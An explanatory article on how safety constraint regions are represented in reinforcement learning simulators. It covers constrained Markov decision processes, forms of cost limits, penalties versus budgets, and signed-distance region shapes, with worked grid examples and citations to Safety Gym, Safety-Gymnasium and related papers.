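# Representing safety constraint regions in reinforcement learning environments

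## Why simulated environments contain forbidden regions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favors actions that brought higher rewards. Most of this training happens in simulators. Safety researchers often add constraint regions to them, meaning sets of states, usually places, that the agent must avoid or stay within. The designer can build such a region as a wall, a patch of floor that incurs a penalty, an event that ends the run, or a rule that blocks an action. The choice affects what the agent can explore and what it learns.

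### A robot, a green circle and some blue patches

The *Goal* task in Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated environments, roughly consists of steering a small wheeled robot across a flat floor to a green circle while avoiding the blue patches scattered around it. The task's first level with safety requirements has eight of these patches, known as hazards. They don't physically obstruct the robot, so it can drive straight over them.

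The agent is the program that drives the robot. The state is the whole situation at one moment, including the robot's position and speed and the locations of the circle and the patches. The agent usually receives only part of the state, called the observation. In the Goal task, the observation includes readings from a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distance in each direction, with 16 readings for the circle and 16 for the patches. An action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each driven wheel. The policy, which training adjusts, is the rule that turns an observation into an action or into probabilities over actions.

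At every step the agent receives a reward of $(D_{last} - D_{now})\beta$, where $D_{last}$ and $D_{now}$ are the distances to the circle before and after the move and $\beta$ is a scale factor. Moving closer gives a positive reward, and moving the same distance away gives an equal negative one. When the agent reaches the circle, it receives a bonus and a new circle appears somewhere else, while the patches stay where they are. An episode, one run from start to reset, lasts 1,000 steps. The simulator then draws new positions for everything. This layout randomization keeps the agent from memorizing one good route.

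Nothing in this reward refers to the blue patches, so an agent that learns from it alone has no reason to go round them. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer suite with a similar task, plots one episode from each of two trained agents. The agent without a safety constraint went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while the constrained agent went round most of them and reached 31. Single episodes only illustrate the behaviour, but they suggest that an agent can avoid most hazards and still reach nearly as many goals, and that it has little incentive to do so unless the designer supplies one.

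### The safe exploration problem

An untrained agent does not know which actions are good, so it has to explore by trying some whose results it cannot predict. Early in training, this looks much like random movement. *Safety Gym* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a factory robot arm that starts out flailing as it learns to assemble widgets, with people working nearby. For one arm, the company can put up a barrier or cut the power when somebody comes close, but those fixes stop working once a system operates under a wider range of conditions. The safe exploration problem is how to build an agent that respects safety requirements both during and after learning, even though it learns by trying things and some of them are harmful.

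Exploration in a simulator is usually harmless, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) acknowledge in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind OpenAI's suite. They built a simulator with forbidden regions because they expected some problems, especially those involving people, to prove too hard to simulate, so that training would have to move into the real world. With simulated hazards, researchers can count how often each training method drives into them before anyone tries the method on a machine that can do damage. Forbidden regions also matter when training stays in the simulator, because engineers move some trained policies onto physical robots, and a policy that learned unsafe shortcuts in simulation is likely to keep taking them.

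How safely an agent can explore depends heavily on what it knows beforehand. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small grid on which a robot that is not waterproof must cross an island to reach a goal. Entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. The agent is told how many grid moves it is from the nearest water cell, and Leike and colleagues ask that this number stay above zero even while the agent is learning. That is at least a reasonable requirement when the agent has this information, but mostly not when it lacks such help, because an agent that must never enter a region cannot learn about it from its own mistakes. On two navigation tasks in CRAX, each of four constrained training methods went noticeably over its safety limit during training, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to the agent having to discover what is unsafe before it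 can avoid it.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A designer can discourage the robot from entering the blue patches by subtracting a penalty from its reward each time it does, but has to guess in advance how large the penalty must be. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure raise the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that a penalty fixed at the start does nothing to keep the agent within a safety requirement during training, even if the agent ends up careful.

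The mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent, its world and one reward; "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds costs and limits. In full it is a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \{(c_i, d_i)\}_{i=1}^{k}, \mu, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions.
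- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For the robot, this is the physics.
- $r$ is the reward function.
- $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are cost functions. Each returns a number at every step that reports one kind of unsafe contact or entry, and the environment keeps it separate from the reward.
- $d_1, \dots, d_k$ are the limits, one per cost. A limit on expected total cost per episode is also called a budget.
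- $\mu$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws the starting state.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which gives later steps less weight.

For a policy $\pi$, write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ for the expected total of cost $i$:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{i,t}\Big].$$

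The feasible set contains every policy that keeps all its expected costs within the limits, and the agent's task is to find the best policy in that set:

$$\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i,\ i = 1, \dots, k\}, \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J_r(\pi).$$

In this scheme, a cost function represents the constraint region. Let $U$ be the set of states in which the robot is on a blue patch, and let the cost be 1 on every step spent in $U$ and 0 otherwise (an indicator cost). Without discounting, $J_c(\pi)$ is then the expected number of steps per episode that the robot spends on blue. A limit of 25, the value Tomilin and colleagues use in their experiments, would allow an average of 25 steps on blue per 1,000-step episode, or 2.5%, though a single episode can exceed the limit.

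In the Goal task the feasible set is never empty, because the robot starts outside the patches and can stay where it is. Staying there has zero cost but earns no reward, so a low cost means little unless one also looks at the reward.

Published versions of the definition differ in ways that affect comparisons between results. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discounts costs, whereas Ray and colleagues add them up without discounting in their experiments. At a discount factor of 0.99, entering a forbidden region 300 steps into the episode counts for about a twentieth as much as entering it at the start, so the same limit can be far looser when costs are discounted. The definition in CRAX also discounts costs, but it requires the limit to hold from every starting state, whereas Ji and colleagues average over starting states. Tomilin and colleagues nevertheless report scores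 as undiscounted totals, averaged over evaluation episodes.

### Three kinds of region

A blue patch is a keep-out zone, a constraint region that the agent must not enter, whether or not anything solid is there. A collision region is the set of positions in which the agent's body touches another object. A goal area gives reward when the agent, or an object it moves, enters it. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page, which documents the suite's fixed objects, has an example of each. The agent incurs a cost when it enters a hazard or touches a pillar, and it receives a bonus when it reaches the goal.

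Collisions and constraint violations can occur separately. At the first constrained level of the Goal task, a vase also stands on the floor, and the robot can knock into it at no cost because the constraint does not cover it. Driving over a blue patch is a violation even though the robot touches nothing. In the suite's code, a separate setting determines whether an object counts towards the cost, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page. The code's `keepout` parameter sets how much room the simulator leaves around an object when it places the others, and is unrelated to keep-out zones.

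Some constraints require the agent to stay inside a region. In the suite's Circle task, the robot earns reward for driving round a circle and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary outwards. Such regions combine easily with ones the agent must avoid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) builds its set of safe states by intersecting the regions the system must stay inside and then removing the obstacles. The resulting set can have holes and separate pieces, even when each region and obstacle is a simple box.

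### Who decides what

Ray and colleagues divide the work in Safety Gym three ways. The environment reports the cost at each step. The algorithm determines the form of the constraint, for instance a bound on the expected total cost or on the probability of a large total. The human sets the limit. Safety Gym therefore does not define "safe enough". This flexibility lets two research groups use the same blue patches with different limits, but their results are then hard to compare.

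The sample program in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* picks random actions. Each call to the simulator returns an observation, a reward and a cost as separate values, and the program totals the rewards and costs separately. The older Safety Gym put costs in a separate dictionary, with one entry for each kind of unsafe object and one for the aggregate cost.

Critics of the constrained approach object that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so the constraint only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour. Ray and colleagues answer that people can learn cost functions from human data just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. This seems right for regions, since Safety Gym uses the same hazards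 and the same cost for reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box. However, reusing a region across tasks does not help if the designer drew it in the wrong place.

### The environment suites

The environments have grown from small grids to fast physics simulations. AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), from DeepMind, used grids of at most ten by ten cells for eight safety problems, only one of which was safe exploration. Safety Gym (2019) moved to continuous motion, with three robots, randomized layouts, 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. Its software link to the MuJoCo physics simulator lost support after 2021, and Ji and colleagues rebuilt and extended it as Safety-Gymnasium (2023), adding robots, better camera input and tasks for several agents. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) uses the video game Doom, where an agent learns from first-person images and is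 penalized for actions such as standing on lava. CRAX (2026) runs on graphics processors and reaches 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium on three shared tasks. The older suites are still in use. The experiments in *SteinGate* (2026) include Safety-Gymnasium's Goal and Circle tasks, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the 2017 gridworlds to language models as text.

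### The designer's decisions

When designing a forbidden region in a simulated environment, early decisions narrow later ones. For example, a solid wall may need no cost signal, and an agent that cannot sense a region can only find it by driving in.

1. What must the region guarantee: no entry ever, or few entries on average?
2. What shape does it have, and is anything solid there?
3. What signal does the agent get on entry?
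4. How much of the region can the agent perceive before it arrives?
5. Where does the goal area lie in relation to the region?
6. How should training keep the agent within its cost budget?
7. Should a safety filter, a program between agent and environment, change or forbid actions that lead into the region?
8. If nobody can draw the region in advance, what can the agent learn it from?
9. Which tests would reveal that the encoded region fails to do its job?

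## Deciding what the region must guarantee

A rule such as "keep off the blue patches" doesn't specify whether the agent must never touch a blue patch or may touch one occasionally. The designer has to decide this before drawing the region, because the two readings lead to different best policies. The difference is easy to calculate on a small grid.

### Two routes to one goal

An agent starts in one cell of a grid and must reach a goal in another. The direct route takes 4 steps, and the second and third land on hazard cells. A detour takes 10 steps and avoids the hazard cells. Every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 20, so the direct route returns 16 and the detour returns 10, and an agent that learns from this reward alone takes the direct route.

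Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty $p$ for every step on a hazard cell. The direct route then returns $16 - 2p$, which is less than the other route's 10 once $p$ exceeds 3. At $p = 2.9$ the best policy crosses the hazard in every episode, at $p = 3.1$ it never does, and at exactly 3 the two routes are tied. Tuning $p$ therefore cannot reliably produce an agent that crosses only sometimes.

The designer can instead leave the reward alone, count each hazard step as a cost of 1 and set a budget $d$ on the expected total, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Take $d = 1$. A crossing costs 2, so an agent that crosses in a share $q$ of its episodes has to solve

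$$\max_q\; 16q + 10(1-q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2q \le 1.$$

The agent does best by crossing in half of its episodes, which gives an average return of 13. A designer who chose $d = 1$ hoping for at most one hazard step per run would get two in half of the runs.

One more unit of budget would let the agent cross in the remaining half as well, raising the return from 13 to 16. This gain of 3 units of return per unit of cost is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price. The agent's choice also switches at a penalty of 3 per unit of cost.

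Filling the hazard cells with a solid wall leaves only the detour, which returns 10, so the environment needs no cost signal. Ending the episode on entry also works here. The agent enters the hazard on its second step, so the direct route returns −2, far less than the detour.

That result depends on a large goal reward. If the reward is below 8, walking into the hazard becomes the best policy because it stops the step penalties early. With a reward of 5, for example, the detour returns −5, and a termination penalty above 3 is needed to bring the hazard's return below that and make the detour the best policy again.

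*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows the same trap in an environment with four states. The unsafe state is one step from the start and the goal is two. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the best policy heads for the unsafe state unless the reward for arriving there is below −2. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a related fault in robot training, where a violation raises the probability of termination. This scales down all reward from that step, including the penalties meant to discourage rough movement. The proposed fix is to make every reward term non-negative. In the grid, rewards of 0 per step and 5 at the goal would make the hazard worth 0 and the detour worth 5, even without a termination penalty. The agent would then have no reason to hurry unless the designer discounted later rewards.

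So far the agent has always moved as intended. Suppose now that 4 of the detour's 10 steps run beside the hazard, and that on each of them the agent has a 5% chance of slipping into it for one step. The detour's expected cost is $4 \times 0.05 = 0.2$, and the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.95^4$, or 18.5%. A budget of zero now rules out the detour. If the grid also has a wider route of 12 steps, where a slip can't put the agent in the hazard, the agent must take that route to stay within the budget, for a return of 8.

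Each safer route gives up more return per hazard step avoided. Moving from the direct route to the detour gives up 6 units of return to avoid 1.8 expected hazard steps, or about 3.3 units per step. Moving from the detour to the wide route gives up 2 more units to avoid the last 0.2 expected steps, or 10 units per step. With a penalty between 3.3 and 10 per hazard step, the agent therefore takes the detour and still sometimes slips into the hazard. It takes the wide route, which removes those slips, only if the penalty is above 10.

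### Five forms of limit

An expected budget is only one way to limit cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven formulations from the literature. For most constraint regions, the choice is among five of these, which are easiest to state using $C = \sum_t c_t$, the total cost of one episode.

The expected budget limits the average:

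$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d.$$

This suits harm that accumulates and that the operator can average over many runs, such as wear or energy use. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) suggests it for a spacecraft's propellant, heating and actuator use.

A chance constraint limits how often the total reaches some level $m$:

$$\Pr{}_\pi(C \ge m) \le \delta.$$

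With an indicator cost and $m = 1$, it limits the share of episodes with any entry. This suits cases where a single entry does the damage, such as a rover driving off a ledge. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the probability of a violation at each time step, for instance to keep a reactor's temperature below a critical value. A low limit per step can still allow violations in most episodes. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a violation on each step, independently of the others, it has a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000 steps.

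Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst fraction $\alpha$, the limit is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big\{ \nu + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(0,\, C - \nu)\big] \Big\} \le d.$$

The best $\nu$ is the cost that separates the worst episodes from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which the worst episodes exceed it. CVaR suits harm that grows with exposure, where one very long stay is worse than many short ones.

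A per-state limit applies wherever the agent happens to be:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}[c(s,a)] \le d \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

A per-state constraint fits local rules such as a speed limit. Wachi and colleagues discuss a version whose threshold changes over time, as the speed limit does during a drive. The constraint does not account for risk that accumulates over a route. On the slippery grid, the detour satisfies a per-state limit of 0.05 because no single step carries more than a 5% risk, however many such steps the route contains.

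Finally, an almost-sure constraint must hold with probability 1:

$$\Pr{}_\pi(C \le d) = 1.$$

Setting $d = 0$ requires that the agent never enter the region. Wachi and colleagues associate strict versions of this constraint, which apply at every step, with planetary exploration and medical treatment. A map of forbidden cells is not enough to meet this requirement, because a fast robot can still be outside a forbidden patch when it is already too late to brake. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) captures this difference by separating states that are safe now from states that stay safe under the policy. A designer who wants a strict guarantee has to find the control-invariant set, the states from which some sequence of actions keeps the agent safe indefinitely.

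On the grid without slips, limits that sound similar lead to quite different behaviour:

| Limit | Episodes in which the best policy crosses | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 hazard step on average | 50% | 13 |
| At most a 10% chance of any entry | 10% | 10.6 |
| At most 1 hazard step on average in the worst 10% of episodes | 5% | 10.3 |
| Never more than 1 hazard step | 0% | 10 |

Under an almost-sure limit above zero, the agent needs to know how much of its cost budget remains. Wachi and colleagues show that such a limit is equivalent to requiring, at each step, that the next cost not exceed the remaining budget. On the slippery grid with a limit of 1, the agent could follow the edge of the hazard until its first slip, and would then have to move away. An agent that observes only its position cannot do this, because it would have to act differently in the same cell before and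 after the slip.

Designers can add the remaining budget to the observation and penalize the agent once the budget runs out. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two such schemes. Sauté RL applies an arbitrary penalty and aims never to exceed the budget. A 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues scales the penalty to the cost incurred, so it can also handle softer limits such as an expected budget or CVaR. But it applies the whole accumulated cost as a penalty in the step that exceeds the budget, and the agent has to learn to predict that sudden jump.

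Available software also narrows the choice. According to Wachi and colleagues, the widely used open-source packages mostly implement the expected budget and the almost-sure limit on total cost. Methods for these two forms usually aim to meet the limit by the end of training, while methods that try to keep the agent safe during training mostly rely on step-by-step limits. A designer who needs the agent to be safe during training may therefore have to choose a step-by-step limit for that reason alone.

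### Turning one form into another

A designer with a chance requirement and software for expected budgets is not stuck. With an indicator cost, the chance of any violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations:

$$\Pr{}_\pi(C \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[C].$$

The chance of entering the region is at most the expected cost. This follows from Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. The two can be close. In the slippery detour, the chance of a violation is 18.5% and the expected cost is 0.2. Setting the expected-cost limit to $d = 0.01$ is therefore enough to keep the chance of entry at or below 1%.

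The conversion is conservative. Without slips, a 10% chance constraint lets the agent cross in one episode in ten, while an expected budget of 0.1 allows only one in twenty, since each crossing has a cost of 2. Longer stays inside the region widen the gap.

Small budgets are also hard to learn from because, as Hao and colleagues point out, the cost signal becomes sparse as violations become rare. With $d = 0.01$, an agent on the grid may cross in only one episode in 200, so a batch of 100 episodes will often contain no crossing even when the agent is somewhat over its limit.

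### What an average allows

Ray and colleagues set a budget of 25 for every constrained experiment in Safety Gym, with episodes of 1,000 steps. One policy that meets it spends 25 steps inside a hazard in every episode. Another stays clean in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends the whole of the fortieth inside. Both have an expected cost of 25, so the budget cannot tell them apart. (A robot that starts outside the hazards needs a few steps to reach one, which barely changes the sum.)

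The other forms do distinguish these policies, but they rank them in opposite orders. The steady policy enters the region in every episode and the erratic one in 2.5% of them, so a chance constraint rates the erratic policy as safer. In the worst 2.5% of episodes, the average cost is 25 under the steady policy and 1,000 under the erratic one, so CVaR rates the steady policy as safer. The chance constraint is the sensible choice if the patch stands for a cliff edge, while CVaR is more suitable if it stands for heat or radiation.

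Layout randomization creates a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose the grid's detour takes 10 steps in half of the layouts and 20 in the other half. Crossing the hazard saves 6 units of return in a short-detour layout and 16 in a long-detour one. With a budget of 1 averaged over layouts, the best policy crosses in every long-detour layout and in none of the others. The average then equals the budget, but half of the layouts have no protection. CRAX's stricter definition, which requires the limit to hold from every starting state, would forbid this.

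Engineers outside machine learning tend to find constraints on averages too weak. Bloor and colleagues note that constraints in expectation suit the mathematics of stochastic training but are typically insufficient for most engineering systems. Lu and colleagues advise researchers who set a budget on expected cost to also report violations per run and, where worst cases matter, a measure of them. This takes little extra work, since any simulator that totals cost per episode already has the data.

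### One budget or several

Most environments contain more than one region. Safety Gym reports their costs separately, but Ray and colleagues combined all safety requirements into a single constraint in their experiments. Any step with a violation had a cost of 1, regardless of what the agent touched or how many things it touched at once.

A single budget is simple, but it lets the agent decide how to divide violations between regions, and the agent will choose the region where they earn the most reward. Suppose cutting through a puddle saves 1 unit of return per step and cutting through a flower bed saves 3. The agent will use its entire budget in the flower bed. The designer could set a higher penalty per step there, but would again be guessing how large to make it. Separate budgets, say 20 for the puddle and 0 for the flower bed, express the requirement directly, but training must then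 balance several penalties at once.

Separate limits are hard to avoid when violations are measured in different units. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on spacecraft that catch tumbling objects, uses a method that divides each violation by its typical size, then takes the largest result instead of the sum. This keeps simultaneous violations from adding up to an overwhelming signal and lets the designer add a constraint without retuning the others. However, an agent already committing one large violation receives no extra penalty for a smaller one. Hao and colleagues use a smooth formula with an adjustable setting that ranges from approximating the largest violation to blending all of them.

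The safest default for constraint regions is probably one budget per kind of harm, shared by patches of the same kind. A single total budget makes sense only if the designer doesn't care which rule the agent breaks.

### The argument for separating safety from reward

Ray and colleagues argue that designers should keep safety requirements out of the reward. They start from ordinary safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from circumstances that lead to harm. Engineers already write these requirements as limits, which can be used as constraints almost unchanged.

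A designer who uses a penalty must first translate the desired level of safety into a number. Ray and colleagues object that no invertible map connects the two, at least none that the designer could check before training. In the grid, for example, the penalty of 3 corresponds to every budget between 0 and 2, so the designer cannot recover the requirement from the penalty. Finding the 3 also requires knowing the length and cost of both routes, which is roughly what the agent is supposed to discover. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too low and may learn nothing useful if it is too high. Suppose the slippery grid has no wide route and episodes last at most 50 steps. Standing still then returns −50, which beats a detour with 0.2 expected hazard steps for any penalty above 300.

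They also argue that safety has a saturation point, beyond which lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A budget specifies that point, which a penalty does not. If 0.2 expected hazard steps are acceptable on the slippery grid, a budget of 0.2 leaves the agent on the 10-step detour. A penalty of 12 makes it take the 12-step route, giving up return for more safety than required.

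This last argument also supports the opposite side, because an agent under a budget has an incentive to use it up. With a budget of 1 on the slippery grid, the best policy deliberately crosses the hazard in 44% of episodes. If a designer sets a loose budget to leave room for accidents, the agent will use that room to enter hazards deliberately.

### When a penalty is enough

The opposing case is strongest for regions that the agent must never enter. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim et al., 2021) proves that a finite penalty always suffices for such regions if the world is deterministic and failure follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable. For any penalty above a certain threshold, every optimal policy of the penalized problem is also optimal for the constrained one, so the designer needs to know only that the penalty is large enough. On the grid without slips, penalties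 of 4 and 400 both lead to the detour and a return of 10.

How large that is depends on how far ahead the agent looks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap that pays $-C$ on every later step, and proves that the best policy takes only safe actions if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ bound the reward per step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $H^*$ is the longest time that can pass between the fatal mistake and its consequence. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ must exceed about 1.2 if failure follows within 10 steps, and about 14 if it can take 200. Massiani and colleagues also find that the required penalty grows exponentially with this delay. They conclude that when one unrecoverable event leads to another, the penalty should go on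 the earlier one. For a robot on a shelf, the penalty should be at the edge rather than on the floor below.

The penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. Rewarding the satellite for being near the right height at any speed raised the necessary penalty to 111, because satellites that were bound to fail also received that reward. Subtracting reward for moving fast and using the thruster raised it to 136, because this lowered the value of some safe states. The reward of −1 per step on the grid has the same effect, which is why the agent with a poor goal got a higher return by ending its episode in the hazard.

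Massiani and colleagues show that this result fails for a non-zero budget, because when the designer allows some risk, there may be no penalty that singles out the right policy. In the grid with $d = 1$, for example, the agent always crosses if the penalty is below 3 and never crosses if it is above 3. At 3, every mixture of crossing and not crossing returns 10, including the one the designer wants and the one that crosses every time. The best policy under a budget generally has to randomize, but a plain reward gives an agent no reason to randomize in any particular proportion.

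A different sort of penalty avoids this tie. Instead of charging for every hazard step, the designer can charge only for the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the budget. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves, for the problem it solves at each training update, that this gives the same solutions as the constraint once the penalty factor $\kappa$ is large enough, with the largest Lagrange multiplier as the threshold. On the grid the agent now maximizes

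$$10 + 6q - \kappa \max(0,\, 2q - 1),$$

and for any $\kappa$ above 3 the unique best choice is $q = 1/2$.

The sharp corner in this formula is important because smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, typically match the constraint only as the factor goes to infinity, as *CSPO* (2026) notes. With a squared penalty on the grid, the best policy exceeds the limit by $1.5/\kappa$, so a factor of 10 gives an expected cost of 1.15 instead of 1. Very large factors make training noisier and the agent overcautious. With either kind of penalty, the simulator cannot compute the expected excess from one step, as it could a plain reward, because the excess depends on the average cost of the whole policy. The designer therefore still has to keep cost separate from reward, and has in effect written a constraint.

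Nangue Tasse and colleagues defend the plain version. Like the critics of constraints, they hold that a cost function can be as hard to write as a reward, and they conclude that one good reward is simpler than both. They derive a reward for entering an unsafe state that makes the best policy minimize the chance of ending there, whatever the task:

$$\bar{R} = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

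In this formula, $D$ is the longest expected time any policy needs to finish. $C$ (not a cost here) measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. $C$ is 1 in a deterministic world and approaches 0 as outcomes become more random, so noisier environments need harsher penalties. The entry reward must be just below $\bar{R}$.

Because the formula covers every task with the given range of rewards, it can give a larger penalty than a particular task needs. In the grid with the poor goal, the reward for a single step is between −1 and 4. If no policy takes more than 10 steps to finish, the formula gives a penalty of −50, although anything below −4 is enough from the starting cell. An agent also doesn't usually know $D$ and $C$, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have it estimate the penalty from the values it learns during training.

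Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the learned penalty on a harder version of Safety Gym's Goal task, in which touching a hazard ends the episode. Over ten runs, the agent with the penalty failed far less often than two constrained methods with their cost limit set to zero, but it also earned less reward. This is good evidence for penalties in a narrow case, where every unsafe state ends the episode, all unsafe states are equally bad, and the agent should never enter one. The paper acknowledges the first two conditions as limits of the method, and the third is where theory already favours penalties.

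Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches more directly in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, using simulated buildings where a controller must keep rooms within a comfortable temperature band at low energy cost. A benchmark scored each controller by a weighted sum of comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions. They first used a controller that plans with a model and varied only whether leaving the band was forbidden or penalized. As the theory predicts, the two versions behaved almost identically once the penalty weight exceeded the shadow price. At a lower weight, the penalized version saved 3% on energy and carbon but lost six times as much comfort and scored 7.5% worse.

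However, the shadow price differed between buildings. The weight that did best on the 30 training scenarios scored 3.9% worse than the hard constraint on 48 new buildings, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. Forbidden regions have the same problem when layouts are randomized. On the grid, a penalty of 5 per hazard step is enough when the detour takes 10 steps, but with a 20-step detour the threshold rises to 8 and the agent crosses the hazard. A single weight is dependable only if it is well above the shadow price of every layout, in which case it has the same effect as a constraint.

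Chen and colleagues also found that a penalty can work better than a hard constraint when meeting the requirement takes more effort than it is worth. When they cut the weight on comfort in the scoring to a hundredth of its original value, a suitable penalty beat the hard constraint by 28%. A patch of mud that only slows a robot down is this type of region. The designer knows roughly how much a muddy step slows the robot and can set the penalty to match.

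Learned controllers followed the theory less closely. Chen and colleagues trained an agent with the benchmark's fixed weight on comfort. That weight is about four times the shadow price they had measured, so the best policy should have met the requirement, but the agent did not learn to meet it. A version that corrected each action with a model of the building met the requirement from the start, and one that adjusted the weight during training later overtook that version. The long runs covered only two seeds per method, so the ranking may not be stable. Still, the failure of the fixed weight shows that an agent may not find the best policy even when the penalty is large enough to make that policy safe. The proof by Massiani and colleagues leaves the same gap, since it does not extend to policies represented by neural networks.

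## Drawing the region and choosing whether it is solid

After deciding what a region must guarantee, the designer defines where it is with a function that takes a state and returns either whether the state is inside the region or, more usefully, its distance from the region's edge. The designer separately chooses whether to put anything solid in the region, which largely determines what the agent can learn about the inside.

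### Regions as functions

A few shapes are enough for most environments. For a position $x$, they are:

- a circle with center $c$ and radius $r$: $\|x - c\| \le r$
- a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a line or plane: $a \cdot x \le b$
- a box with center $c$ and half-widths $h_i$: $|x_i - c_i| \le h_i$ for every coordinate $i$
- a polytope, meaning the overlap of several half-spaces: $Ax \le b$, with one row of $A$ per side.

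The same shapes work for quantities other than position. At the easiest level of CRAX's Height task, a humanoid has to keep its center of mass below 1.3 m, so the permitted region is a half-space in height. In the Circle task, Tomilin and colleagues bound only the x coordinate at level 1, which makes the permitted area a strip between two half-spaces, and both coordinates at levels 2 and 3, which makes it a box.

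A yes-or-no test treats a robot 1 cm from a hazard like one on the other side of the room. Signed distance separates them. Take it as positive outside a keep-out zone and negative inside. For a circle it is

$$d(x) = \|x - c\| - r,$$

so a robot 0.5 m from the center of a hazard with a radius of 0.3 m has a signed distance of 0.2 m, and one 0.1 m from the center has −0.2 m. For a half-space it is $(a \cdot x - b)/\|a\|$. The division matters because $x \le 1$ and $10x \le 10$ describe the same half-space, but without it the second version reports distances ten times too large.

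Boxes need slightly more work. With $q_i = |x_i - c_i| - h_i$,

$$d(x) = \big\|\max(q, 0)\big\| + \min\big(\max_i q_i,\, 0\big).$$

The first term gives the distance for points outside the region, and the second gives the depth for points inside. Programmers often use $\max_i q_i$ alone, which is exact except near the corners. A point 0.3 m past a corner in one direction and 0.4 m past it in the other is 0.5 m away, but the shortcut gives 0.4 m. This error is cautious for a keep-out zone because it underestimates the distance.

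Signed distances also combine easily. Taking the minimum of several regions' signed distances gives their union, taking the maximum gives their intersection, and changing the sign swaps inside and outside. A floor with eight round hazards can be represented by one function, $\min_i (\|x - c_i\| - r_i)$. The sign of the result is always correct, but its magnitude can be wrong where regions overlap.

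Staying inside a region and staying out of one are not equally hard. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* defines both constraints for boxes and polytopes. To stay inside a box, the agent must satisfy all four inequalities at once, while to stay out it only has to break any one of them. The midpoint between two positions inside the box is always inside too, but the midpoint between safe positions on opposite sides of an obstacle may be inside the obstacle. A policy that averages a left-hand route and a right-hand route can therefore steer into the obstacle.

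### Making room for the robot's body

These functions treat the robot as a point. If the robot is a disc of radius $\rho$, it touches a circular hazard when the distance between their centers is $r + \rho$ or less. The designer can keep the point test and enlarge the region instead, usually with an extra margin $m$:

$$d(x) > \rho + m.$$

For a hazard of radius 0.3 m, a robot of radius 0.1 m, and a margin of 0.05 m (2 cm for position error and 3 cm for travel between checks), the robot's center must stay more than 0.45 m from the hazard's center. The forbidden area for the robot's center is 2.25 times the hazard's area, so small margins quickly use up free space on a crowded floor. For a "stay inside" region, the robot's radius and the margin are subtracted from the boundary's radius. A boundary 1.125 m from the center, as in CRAX's Circle task, becomes a limit of 0.975 m for the same robot's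 center.

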